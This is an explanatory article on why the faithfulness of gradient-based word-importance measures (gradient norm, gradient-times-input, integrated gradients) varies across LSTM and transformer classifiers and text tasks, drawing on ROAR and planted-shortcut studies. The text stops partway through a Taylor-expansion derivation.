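# Why the faithfulness of gradient-based importance measures varies across model architectures and text tasks

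## Importance scores for words, and what makes them faithful

An importance measure helps explain a neural network's output by giving each part of the input a number meant to reflect how much that part mattered. In text, the parts are words or fragments of words, and software usually shows the numbers as a heat map over the sentence. Developers want these maps mostly for debugging. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of film-review classifiers that largely ignore the prose when a review contains a rating such as "7 / 10". A heat map that highlighted the rating most strongly would let a developer catch the problem.

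Several popular measures start from the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to the input, but they do not work equally well everywhere. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) tested four importance measures on eight datasets with two types of network in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. No measure was best in every case, and how well each one did depended on both the network and the task. Explaining that pattern requires attention to what each measure computes, because several of them are equivalent on simple models but differ on others.

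### From tokens to a label

A text classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that gives the token's position in a continuous space. *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014) used ten numbers per word, while current language models use thousands. Training adjusts the embeddings together with the rest of the network's weights. The later layers combine the embeddings and output one raw score per class, called a logit. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one (with two classes, a sigmoid function can be applied to a single logit instead). The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

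Embedding words as vectors makes gradients possible, because a vector, unlike the word "dull", can change by a small amount. But the gradient describes the effect of small changes that usually produce vectors that don't correspond to any word.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network, which processes tokens one after another and carries a running state from each step to the next. It also keeps a longer-lasting store, called the cell state, and uses gates to control the flow of information. *Neural Sequence Modeling* (Mueller, 2026) defines a gate as a learned mechanism for filtering or transmitting information. In practice, a gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector. The forget gate shrinks parts of the old cell state, the input gate sets how much of the new token enters, and the output gate sets how much of the cell state passes into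 the running state. A bidirectional LSTM runs one such chain from left to right and another from right to left, then joins the two. Information about an early word therefore passes through many multiplications before it reaches the classifier.

A transformer processes all positions in parallel. Each position holds a vector that begins as the token's embedding, and every layer adds to it twice. First, an attention block adds a weighted sum of information from other positions. The network computes the weights afresh for each text, so "not" can alter the vector at "good". Then a feed-forward block transforms each position's vector on its own and adds the result. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call this running total the residual stream in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, because layers add to it rather than replace it. Layer normalisation also rescales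 the vectors. In BERT and RoBERTa, the transformers that Bastings and Madsen and their colleagues tested, every position can draw on every other, whereas in the decoder-only models behind today's chatbots, a position draws only on itself and earlier ones.

### Three measures from one gradient

Here $f(x)$ is the logit of the class in question, $x_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th token, and $\nabla_{x_i} f(x)$ is the gradient, which lists the slopes of the logit with respect to each number in that embedding. The argument for using the gradient comes from linear models, where people read the weights directly. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) reasoned that even a very nonlinear network is approximately linear close to a given input, with the gradient acting as the weights. They used the size of the gradient as the score.

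The **gradient norm** is the length of that vector, in the L1 sense (add up the absolute values) or the L2 sense (the ordinary Euclidean length):

$$\text{norm}_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert$$

**Gradient-times-input** is the dot product of the gradient with the embedding itself, so it can come out positive or negative:

$$\text{GxI}_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "no information". For text they recommend zero vectors. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies by the difference between the two:

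$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The **removal effect** needs no gradient. Delete or mask the token, or set its embedding to zero, run the network again and record the change:

$$\text{removal}_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without token } i)$$

The last three quantities can all be described by giving each token a dial that multiplies its embedding, set to 1 when the word is fully present and 0 when it is removed. Gradient-times-input is the slope of the logit with respect to one token's dial when all the dials are at 1. (Denil and colleagues derived the dot product in much the same way, by differentiating with respect to the entry that marks which word is present.) Integrated gradients from a zero baseline turns all the dials up together from 0 to 1 and averages the slope for the token in question along the way. Ancona, Öztireli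 and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the removal effect, when removal means zeroing the embedding, is also an average slope, but with only that token's dial moving while the others stay at 1.

The gradient norm does not specifically measure the effect of making a word more or less present, because it contains no information about where the word's embedding lies. It covers movement in every direction, including directions unrelated to the word's presence.

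These measures need very different amounts of computation. The gradient norm and gradient-times-input each take one forward and one backward pass. Removal takes one forward pass per token plus one for the full text. For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%. Madsen and colleagues used 50 steps, which took roughly 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient.

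The extra computation gives integrated gradients several guaranteed properties. The scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, even if their internal structures differ. A feature also gets a nonzero score if changing it alone changes the output, whereas a plain gradient can score such a feature zero where the function is flat (saturation). Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies these properties and a few others, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, points out that each uniqueness proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs also do not establish that the scores match what a particular network used.

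Comparisons of gradient-based measures also include attention weights and LIME. Attention weights are the weights in the sum that an attention block computes. Bastings and Filippova (2020) object in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that these weights describe a single point in the computation, where the vectors may already contain information from other words. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME, which deletes random sets of words, records the outputs, and fits a small linear model to the results.

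### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Take a linear classifier for two-word film reviews. Its logit for "positive" is

$$f(x) = v_1 \cdot x_1 + v_2 \cdot x_2 - 0.5$$

with weights $v_1 = (3, 4)$ for the first position and $v_2 = (1, 0)$ for the second. The review is "simply superb", and the embeddings are $(0.4, -0.2)$ for "simply" and $(2, 1)$ for "superb". The first word contributes $3 \times 0.4 - 4 \times 0.2 = 0.4$ and the second contributes $1 \times 2 + 0 \times 1 = 2$. The logit is $0.4 + 2 - 0.5 = 1.9$, which a sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.87 that the review is positive.

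Because the function is linear, the gradient for each word is its weight vector at every input. The L2 norms are $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ and $1$. Gradient-times-input gives the two contributions, 0.4 and 2. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives the same values, because averaging a constant gradient along a path doesn't change it. Zeroing out "simply" lowers the logit from 1.9 to 1.5, a drop of 0.4. Zeroing out "superb" lowers it from 1.9 to −0.1, a drop of 2, and flips the label.

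| Word | Gradient norm (L2) | Gradient-times-input | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simply | 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| superb | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Three columns agree exactly, and the entries in each sum to 2.4, the difference between the logit of the review (1.9) and that of an empty one (−0.5). The gradient norm ranks the words in the opposite order, scoring "simply" five times as high as the word that decides the label. The norm also doesn't show whether a word counts for or against the positive label. If the embedding of "simply" were $(-0.4, 0.2)$, the word would count against the positive label, with a score of −0.4, but its norm would still be 5. If the classifier used the same weight vector for both positions, as a model that just adds up embeddings does, every word in every review would get the same norm, so the norm could not rank them.

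More generally, Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and removal by zeroing are equivalent when the model is linear. They also prove that the scores of every group of features add up to the effect of deleting that group only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. This is because a text of $n$ words has $2^n$ subsets that one might delete, but the explanation has only $n$ scores to describe the results.

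Very little curvature is enough to make the three methods disagree. If we explain the probability in the example instead of the logit, the sigmoid becomes part of the function, and "superb" scores 0.23 by gradient-times-input, 0.41 by integrated gradients and 0.39 by removal.

Some trained networks do behave almost linearly, though. Ancona and colleagues trained a very shallow network on IMDB film reviews and found that all the methods they compared agreed, as if each word contributed regardless of its context. When they trained an LSTM on the same reviews, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT gave different results, although DeepLIFT had closely approximated integrated gradients on other networks. Since the task was the same, the difference came from the architecture. They deliberately kept both models simple, so the result is only weak evidence about larger ones.

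### Sensitivity, contribution and removal

People use importance scores to find out at least three things about a word: how sensitive the output is to it, how much of the output it accounts for, and what would happen without it. In the linear example the last two are the same, but in most networks all three differ.

An investment example from Ancona and colleagues separates sensitivity from contribution. Suppose capital after ten years is $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two initial investments. Someone with more money to invest should compare the slopes, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second investment. But if the investor originally put $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. It is therefore correct to rank the second investment higher by slope and the first higher by contribution.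 Bastings and Filippova call the slope *sensitivity* and a word's effect on the prediction *saliency*. They class gradients as measures of sensitivity, and gradient-times-input and integrated gradients as measures of saliency.

The same split appeared in early work on text. Li and colleagues gave a simple recurrent network the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". Gradient sizes were high in the second clause and low in the first, which would suggest that "hate" had little influence on the output. Yet the network labelled the whole sentence very negative and "though the plot is interesting" on its own as positive, so the first clause must have made the label negative. Li and colleagues took this as a limitation of first derivatives in highly nonlinear cases.

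A word's contribution to the output differs from the effect of removing it when words depend on each other. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, which gives an output of 1. Integrated gradients credits all of it to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value and determines the output all along the path. Yet removing either feature reduces the output to 0, so each has a removal effect of 1, and the two effects add up to twice the output. A phrase that works only when both of its words are present has this structure. One can reasonably say that either word was essential, or that they should share the credit, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one division of the credit over another is "somewhat subjective".

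Redundancy has the opposite effect. When several features carry the same evidence, removing any one changes the output little, and the output falls noticeably only after several are removed. Ancona and colleagues suspected a similar effect in a network for handwritten digits. When they deleted pixels in order of importance, the ranking by single removals lowered the output faster at first, but the ranking by integrated gradients overtook it after about 20 pixels.

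This helps explain some well-known disagreements between methods. Bastings and colleagues show a film-review sentence in which a BERT classifier's token "eastwood" gets the highest score by gradient norm, the lowest by both gradient-times-input and LIME, and a middling one by integrated gradients. The output may be very sensitive to changes in the token's vector even though the name itself counts against the label, in which case none of these methods is wrong. But a developer who suspects that the model has tied actors' names to sentiment still can't tell from these scores whether it has. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) recommends comparing local explanations (raw slopes) and global ones (slopes multiplied by the input) separately. This is sound advice, but few heat maps make it easy to follow.

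### Faithful and plausible

A score can also look right but be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and *plausible* if it convinces people.

An explanation can look absurd to a reader and still be faithful to the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it got 94% of held-out messages right. LIME's explanation for one message gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. These words are no guide to telling a Christian from an atheist, but it is believable that the classifier relied on them, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages and 99% of those belonged to the atheism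 class. A heat map that highlighted "God" and "church" would have made more sense to most readers, but it would have misled them if the classifier was in fact relying on the headers.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also warn against scoring explanations by how much they help users. A system that highlighted random content words when the model was right and random punctuation when it was wrong would help its users a great deal, even though none of its highlights would be faithful.

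Jacovi and Goldberg's definition leaves open what counts as a model's reasoning. They acknowledge that the field has no standard formal definition, only tests that rest on assumptions. For heat maps, the assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. This is true of the two-word classifier but doubtful for any network in which "not" changes the meaning of "good". They accept that hardly any heat map of a modern network would qualify if independence were a strict requirement. They expect strict faithfulness to remain out of reach, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses something, and they propose grading faithfulness instead. One proposal is to grade it separately for each model and task. They suggest that a method might be faithful enough for the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

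## The evidence that faithfulness depends on the model and the task

Jacovi and Goldberg proposed grading faithfulness separately for each model and task, which would be unnecessary if one importance measure were the most faithful everywhere. In 2021, two teams tested whether one is, using quite different designs. Madsen and colleagues masked the words that a measure ranked highest, retrained the model, and checked how much its performance fell. Bastings and colleagues planted artificial cues in the training data and checked whether the measure ranked those cues highest. Both teams concluded that the best measure depends on the model and the task. They also agree on much of the detail, but not on integrated gradients.

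### Mask, retrain, rescore

Masking important tokens should reduce a model's performance more than masking random ones. But if the model was trained on unmasked text, its performance may drop just because half-masked text is unlike its training data. Hooker and colleagues had found the same problem with image classifiers and addressed it with ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which trains a new model on the masked data. Masked inputs then resemble the training data, so only the missing information can reduce performance.

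Retraining creates a difficulty of its own when a text contains the same evidence twice. Madsen and colleagues give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose a measure correctly gives "great" the top score. Once a mask covers "great", the new model can learn to rely on "liked" and do just as well, which makes the measure look wrong. They therefore recompute the scores after every round, a procedure they call Recursive ROAR:

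1. Train a model on the full texts and score every token with the importance measure.
2. Replace the top-scored 10% of tokens in each text with a mask token, which keeps the length of the text the same.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and record its performance.
4. Score the remaining tokens with the new model, mask another 10%, and repeat until nothing is left.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen tokens, for comparison.

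In the example, "liked" should get the top score in the second round and be removed too. Madsen and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 16 features, four of which carried the same information. Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as removing the four informative features first, but plain ROAR did not. On the real datasets, they also tried masking one token at a time, for up to ten tokens. This changed the curves but not the conclusions.

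The eight datasets cover very different kinds of text. In SST and IMDB, the model classifies the sentiment of film reviews, which are about 20 tokens long in SST and 180 in IMDB. Two medical tasks use hospital records of more than 2,000 tokens on average, one to detect diabetes and one to tell chronic from acute anaemia. In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The bAbI tasks consist of questions about artificial stories, and the answer depends on one sentence of the story in bAbI-1, two in bAbI-2 and three in bAbI-3. Madsen and colleagues trained RoBERTa and a bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer on top for each dataset, five times each with different random seeds.

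They reduce each curve to one number, the relative area between curves (RACU). Let $r_i$ be the share of tokens masked at step $i$, $p_i$ the performance when the measure picks the tokens, $b_i$ the performance when chance picks them, and $b_I$ the performance with everything masked. Then

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{I-1} \tfrac{1}{2}(r_{i+1}-r_i)\big[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\big]}{\sum_{i=1}^{I-1} \tfrac{1}{2}(r_{i+1}-r_i)\big[(b_i-b_I)+(b_{i+1}-b_I)\big]}$$

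The score's numerator is the area between the random curve and the measure's curve, counted as negative where masking by the measure lowers performance less than masking at random. The denominator is the same area for an ideal measure, for which the first masking step removes all the usable information. A higher score means the measure is more faithful, and a score of zero or below means it did no better than chance.

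These are the average scores, in per cent, for the three gradient-based measures. (The gradient norm here is a close relative of the one defined earlier. Madsen and colleagues differentiate with respect to the vector that marks which vocabulary word is present, and take the L2 norm of that.)

| Dataset | LSTM: gradient norm | LSTM: gradient-times-input | LSTM: integrated gradients | RoBERTa: gradient norm | RoBERTa: gradient-times-input | RoBERTa: integrated gradients |
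|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| IMDB | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| Anaemia | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

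The largest change between the two models was for integrated gradients on SNLI. It was the best of the three measures for RoBERTa, at 56.7 (95% interval 55.6 to 57.7), and the worst for the LSTM, at −13.9 (−18.9 to −8.9). On bAbI-3, its score was instead positive for the LSTM, at 25.9 (16.8 to 34.4), and negative for RoBERTa, at −27.9 (−77.0 to −9.9). The gradient norm on IMDB was indistinguishable from chance for the LSTM, at 3.1 (−0.2 to 5.5), but was 25.4 (23.4 to 28.5) for RoBERTa.

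The IMDB result is the most convincing of these, though the least dramatic. The SNLI test masks only one of the two sentences, and the other is informative enough that the LSTM still scores 67% when the first is fully masked, compared with 78% on intact data. Because masking could lower its accuracy by only 11 points, a RACU of −13.9 means that the measure's curve lay at most about 1.5 points above the random one on average. RoBERTa's accuracy could fall by 20 points, so its score of 56.7 corresponds to a larger gap, of up to 11 points. On bAbI-3, RoBERTa was unstable, with an average accuracy of 81% and an interval that reached down to 61%, and the pattern of masks may also have revealed the answers. On IMDB, both models scored at least 90% on intact reviews but 33% on fully masked ones, a range wide enough to show clearly whether a measure does better than random.

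Faithfulness varies just as clearly with the task. For both models, integrated gradients had the highest average faithfulness of the three measures on both sentiment datasets and the lowest on diabetes and all three bAbI tasks. The task predicts this measure's rank better than the architecture does, with SNLI as the main exception. All three measures did poorly on anaemia, where the LSTM's intervals for gradient norm and gradient-times-input all included zero. The models are also harder to compare on the medical records, because RoBERTa received only the first 512 tokens.

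Madsen and colleagues also evaluated the LSTM's attention weights, which were among the best measures on every dataset except SST. They left out RoBERTa's attention because it has many attention heads and therefore no single obvious score per token. For most measures, the model's performance dropped most within the first 10% or 20% of tokens masked, so the top of a ranking tended to be more reliable than the rest.

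Every point on these curves comes from a newly trained model, so the results describe an architecture trained on a task, not the particular model a developer wants to debug.

### Planted shortcuts

Testing faithfulness on a particular model requires knowing which tokens the model relies on. Bastings and colleagues control this by adding an artificial rule to the data. They take texts from a real dataset, insert invented tokens at random positions, label the texts by the rule, and add them to the dataset, making it 20% larger. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that the protocol matters because it provides controlled knowledge of what the model uses, which human annotations of important words cannot.

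They used three kinds of shortcut. In the *single token* version, one invented token means label 0 and another means label 1. In the *token in context* version, those tokens determine the label only if a third invented token also appears. In the *ordered pair* version, both label tokens appear and their order determines the label. The two-token versions imitate real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10", where "3" alone doesn't indicate a film's rating. In these versions, they also put one of the tokens into some of the ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a model would be less likely to treat texts with invented tokens differently from those without.

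Then they checked that the models had learned the rule. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, every trained model got at least 99.7% right. Models of the same types that had seen only the original data got 50%, the same as guessing, so nothing else in those texts could predict the labels. Learning the rule lowered average accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points. A model could still have combined the shortcut with real sentiment words that happened to agree with it, so they repeated the test with shortcuts that contradicted the original label and got very similar results.

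The main score is precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that are shortcut tokens. It covers only the top token when the shortcut is a single token, and the top two in the other versions. A second score, mean rank, measures how far down the ranking one must go to find all the shortcut tokens. Bastings and colleagues ran the test on BERT and a bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer. The datasets were SST2 (a version of SST), IMDB and Toxicity, a set of Wikipedia comments of which 9% are toxic.

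| Dataset and shortcut | LSTM: gradient-times-input | LSTM: gradient norm (L2) | BERT: gradient-times-input | BERT: gradient norm (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single token | 1.00 | .95 | .29 | .99 |
| SST2, token in context | .76 | .50 | .58 | .99 |
| SST2, ordered pair | .92 | .51 | .31 | 1.00 |
| IMDB, single token | 1.00 | 1.00 | .59 | .99 |
| IMDB, token in context | .35 | .50 | .35 | .87 |
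| IMDB, ordered pair | .81 | .52 | .50 | .96 |
| Toxicity, single token | 1.00 | .37 | .41 | .99 |
| Toxicity, token in context | .68 | .54 | .43 | .99 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | .88 | .56 | .47 | 1.00 |

For BERT, the gradient norm was nearly perfect, scoring .87 to 1.00. Gradient-times-input ranked a lone shortcut token first in only 29% to 59% of texts, even though that token alone determined the label. For the LSTM, it ranked the token first every time. A developer debugging this BERT model with gradient-times-input would often have missed even such a simple shortcut.

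The gradient norm's scores of about .5 for the LSTM are well above those of random rankings, which reached at most .10 in these settings. A score of .5 would result if the norm ranked one of the two shortcut tokens at the top in nearly every text and missed the other. The mean ranks are consistent with this. On IMDB, one had to go down 22 tokens on average to find both tokens of the token-in-context shortcut, and 50 to find both tokens of the ordered pair. The norm's .37 on Toxicity also understates its performance. The lone shortcut token had a mean rank of 2 there, so when the norm didn't rank it first, it usually ranked it close to first.

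For the LSTM, good scores on single-token shortcuts did not carry over to pairs. Gradient-times-input fell from 1.00 to between .35 and .92, so a test with only single-token shortcuts would have made it look flawless. On IMDB with the token in context, its mean rank was 212, worse than the 161 for a random order. One possible reason is that gradient-times-input, unlike a norm, can give a shortcut token a negative score, which drops it to the bottom of the ranking. The LSTM's gradient norm also fell, from at least .95 to about .5 on both film-review datasets, while BERT's hardly changed.

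LIME's scores varied less between the two models than those of either gradient-based measure in the table. With 3,000 altered copies of each text, LIME scored .66 to 1.00 for the LSTM and .59 to 1.00 for BERT. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline scored .67 to 1.00 for the LSTM but only .29 to .59 for BERT. A mask-token baseline raised BERT's scores in most settings, but they stayed below those of the gradient norm. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences mean little, but the difference between .29 and .99 is large enough to matter.

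### What the two tests agree on

On film reviews, the two tests mostly rank the two simplest measures, gradient-times-input and the gradient norm, in the same order. For LSTMs, gradient-times-input beat the norm by more than 20 RACU points on both SST and IMDB. With two-token shortcuts, it also had higher precision in three of the four film-review settings, the exception being IMDB with the token in context. Single-token shortcuts were too easy to separate the measures. For RoBERTa and BERT, the order reversed, and the norm led by 7 to 9 RACU points and by .40 or more in precision.

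This agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. Recursive ROAR retrains the model many times and relies on the words people wrote in their reviews, while the planted-shortcut test relies on invented tokens and does not retrain the model. A flaw in one test would therefore be unlikely to produce the same reversal in the other.

Two studies disagree about integrated gradients on transformers. Madsen and colleagues found it the best of the gradient-based measures for RoBERTa on IMDB, with a RACU of 35.1 against 25.4 for the gradient norm. Bastings and colleagues found it far worse than the gradient norm for BERT on the same dataset. Both used a zero baseline for these results. With that baseline, Bastings and colleagues found that integrated gradients had the same precision as gradient-times-input for BERT in all nine settings, to two decimal places, whereas Madsen and colleagues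 found that it had about twice the RACU of gradient-times-input for RoBERTa on IMDB.

The two studies differed in model, task and metric. One used RoBERTa and the other BERT. Sentiment in a real review comes from many words, while a planted shortcut consists of one or two. RACU measures the whole ranking, while precision measures only the top. The published results don't separate the effects of these differences, so neither study settles how faithful integrated gradients is for transformers.

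### Three architectures of language model

The same variation appeared outside text classification. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, compared three language models, which predict the next word: an LSTM, a QRNN (a faster relative of the LSTM that uses convolutions for much of its computation) and a 16-layer transformer. To limit the test to grammar, they replaced each model's final layer with a small classifier that predicts only whether the next verb is singular or plural, or the next pronoun masculine or feminine.

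They tested gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the scores from many copies of the input (30 here), each with random noise added. They first tested plausibility. If a model predicts a plural verb after "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", it should do so because of "companies", so that word should score higher than the singular nouns "U.S." and "Europe". If the model wrongly predicts a singular verb, one of the singular nouns should score higher than "companies".

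For the transformer, SmoothGrad was best on all four test sets and passed between 84% and 99% of cases. For the QRNN, integrated gradients was best on three of the four, passing between 70% and 80% of cases on those three. For the LSTM, integrated gradients was best on newspaper sentences and SmoothGrad was best on the rest. Gradient-times-input passed 30% and 40% of cases for the LSTM on the two artificial test sets, where random scores would have passed half.

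Ding and Koehn also used two tests of consistency as proxies for faithfulness. The first replaced nouns with others of the same number or gender, such as "nun" with "woman", and measured the correlation between the scores before and after. The second compared each model's scores with those of a smaller model trained to imitate it. SmoothGrad gave the most consistent scores for the transformer in both tests. For the LSTM, integrated gradients was clearly more consistent when the nouns changed (correlations of .70 to .80, against .40 to .56 for SmoothGrad) and was also more consistent in most comparisons with the smaller model.

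Both kinds of test are weaker evidence about faithfulness than a planted shortcut, because scores can be perfectly consistent but wrong, and the plausibility test assumes that the model follows the grammar. Ding and Koehn found a case in which a small transformer correctly predicted a singular verb while all three methods gave the top score to a noun that was not the subject. The plausibility test can't show whether all three methods failed or the model got the right answer from the wrong noun.

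Their results do show that a small change to the model can change the result. On one set of artificial sentences, the pass rate of integrated gradients rose from 80% to 98% when the QRNN was replaced by one with one layer fewer, trained to imitate the original. They also tested the gradient norm, and the pattern from film reviews did not appear. The norm had a higher pass rate than gradient-times-input on all four test sets for the LSTM, but a lower one on three of them for the transformer. The test favors measures that can be negative, which might explain the transformer's result but makes the LSTM's more surprising. So gradient-times-input may be preferable on LSTMs for sentiment classification but not on LSTMs in general.

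### A study in which gradients won everywhere

A year before these studies, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) reached a simpler conclusion in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, finding that gradient-based explanations were best for all three of their models and all three of their tasks. The models were BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network, which passes small filters over neighbouring words. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of tweets, classifying the sentiment of long film reviews, and e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people have marked the important words.

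Part of the disagreement comes from how they scored and grouped the methods. Their overall ranking averages five properties, including faithfulness and plausibility (agreement with the words that people marked). The category "gradient-based" is also broad. It covered three methods, each in two versions (the L2 norm or the average over the embedding dimensions), but did not include integrated gradients. The claim that gradient-based methods rank first everywhere can therefore be true even if the top-ranked version changes from case to case.

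Atanasova and colleagues tested faithfulness separately by masking the top-scored 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of tokens, without retraining, and computing the area under the performance curve. A lower area means performance fell faster, so the measure is more faithful. The L2 versions had the lowest area in all nine combinations of model and task. The averaged version of gradient-times-input ranks words exactly as the dot product does, because the average is the dot product divided by the number of dimensions. It did much worse than the L2 versions. For BERT on e-SNLI, its area was 57.0, slightly worse than 56.1 for random scores, while the gradient norm had 38.0.

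Atanasova and colleagues agree with the two 2021 studies that the norm beats gradient-times-input for BERT, but the results for LSTMs conflict. On tweets the LSTM's gradient norm had an area of 37.2 against 48.7 for gradient-times-input, and on film reviews 36.2 against 43.6, the opposite of what Madsen and colleagues found for sentiment. One possible cause is the lack of retraining, since a model's performance on masked text can fall for reasons other than missing information. The networks also differed, and the label "LSTM" is not specific enough to predict which measure will work. Both 2021 studies put an attention layer on top of their LSTMs, which gives the classifier direct access to every position, whereas Atanasova and colleagues passed the final output of the recurrent layers to ordinary linear layers.

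The film-review results also deserve less weight than the others. The LSTM reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances the classes) of only .57 on the test reviews, so its curve started low and had little room to fall. For BERT and the convolutional network, the best areas were 49.1 and 49.0, with standard deviations of 9.2 and 5.6 over five training runs. Random scores gave 49.3, so even the best methods did no better than chance. Even in the study that seems to favour one family of methods everywhere, the best method's faithfulness depended heavily on the task.

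### Decoder-only models in 2025 and 2026

In the recent experiment most similar to the planted-shortcut test, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews after inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training data, but accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when they contained the name planted in negative ones.

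Eshuijs and colleagues then tested how well each method's scores separated the shortcut name from random names. Integrated gradients did worse than LIME and a new method that traces the label back through individual attention heads. Integrated gradients also did poorly on BERT, but Eshuijs and colleagues used a more realistic shortcut, one that influences the label without fully determining it. They did not test the gradient norm or gradient-times-input, so their results don't show whether the norm's near-perfect performance on BERT extends to GPT-2.

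Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested a larger set of seven language models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English tasks. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, deleted the rest and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random sets of tokens of equal size. A method's win rate is the share of random sets it beats, so 50% is chance.

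The gradient's win rate varied widely across models and tasks. On e-SNLI it was 29.5% for GPT-2 and 97.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. But the same Llama model had win rates between 42% and 47% on short film reviews, long film reviews and news topics, which is worse than picking tokens at random. Qwen 2.5 had a win rate of 91.4% on long film reviews and about 55% on everything else. Of 56 combinations of model, task and method (gradient or attention), 18 fell below 50%, most of them with the gradient. In these cases the gradient tended to give its highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence.

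GPT-2's result is weak evidence about its architecture, however. Basu and Chakraborty prompted the models without training them on the tasks, and when they tested different prompts, GPT-2 got only 31% to 34% of e-SNLI examples right, about what random guessing would achieve with three labels. Rewording the prompt changed the gradient's win rate on that task from 14.7% to 68.6%. When a model is guessing, there may be no stable evidence to identify. Llama's 97.2% is more robust. It was still 90.1% when Basu and Chakraborty replaced the unwanted tokens with words from other texts instead of deleting them. The same change lowered one of attention's win rates from 86.4% to 42.6%.

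*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information (2026)* suggests one reason why rankings of methods shift. It compares methods while letting each keep the same amount of text, and finds that they pick out different kinds of evidence. Some focus on a small set of tokens that is enough to preserve the prediction, while others focus on a broad set whose removal damages it. Tasks that depend on one phrase could therefore favour different methods than tasks that depend on a whole document.

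Basu and Chakraborty's results for BERT are a small example of this. They also tested how much of the prediction remains when the model sees only the top-scored tokens. On the short reviews of SST-2, LIME scored .62, integrated gradients .49 and the gradient .39. On the long reviews of IMDB, the gradient scored highest at .52, followed by LIME at .18 and integrated gradients at .15. The architecture and the kind of label were the same in both cases, but the IMDB texts were about ten times as long.

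## Flat and curved functions: when the slope at a point misses the effect of a word

The most direct explanation for why the same measure can work on one network and fail on another is the shape of the function each network computes. A gradient is the slope of the output at the actual input. Removing a word is a large step away from that point, because it moves the word's embedding all the way to a mask embedding or to zero. The slope predicts the result of such a step only if the function is nearly straight the whole way. Gradient-times-input will therefore misjudge a word's effect if the output flattens or bends between the text with the word and the text without it.

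The first two premises are true by definition, and the third follows from calculus. For a smooth function of one variable, Taylor's theorem gives

$$f(x) - f(0) = x f'(x) - \tfrac{1}{2} x^2 f''(\xi)$$

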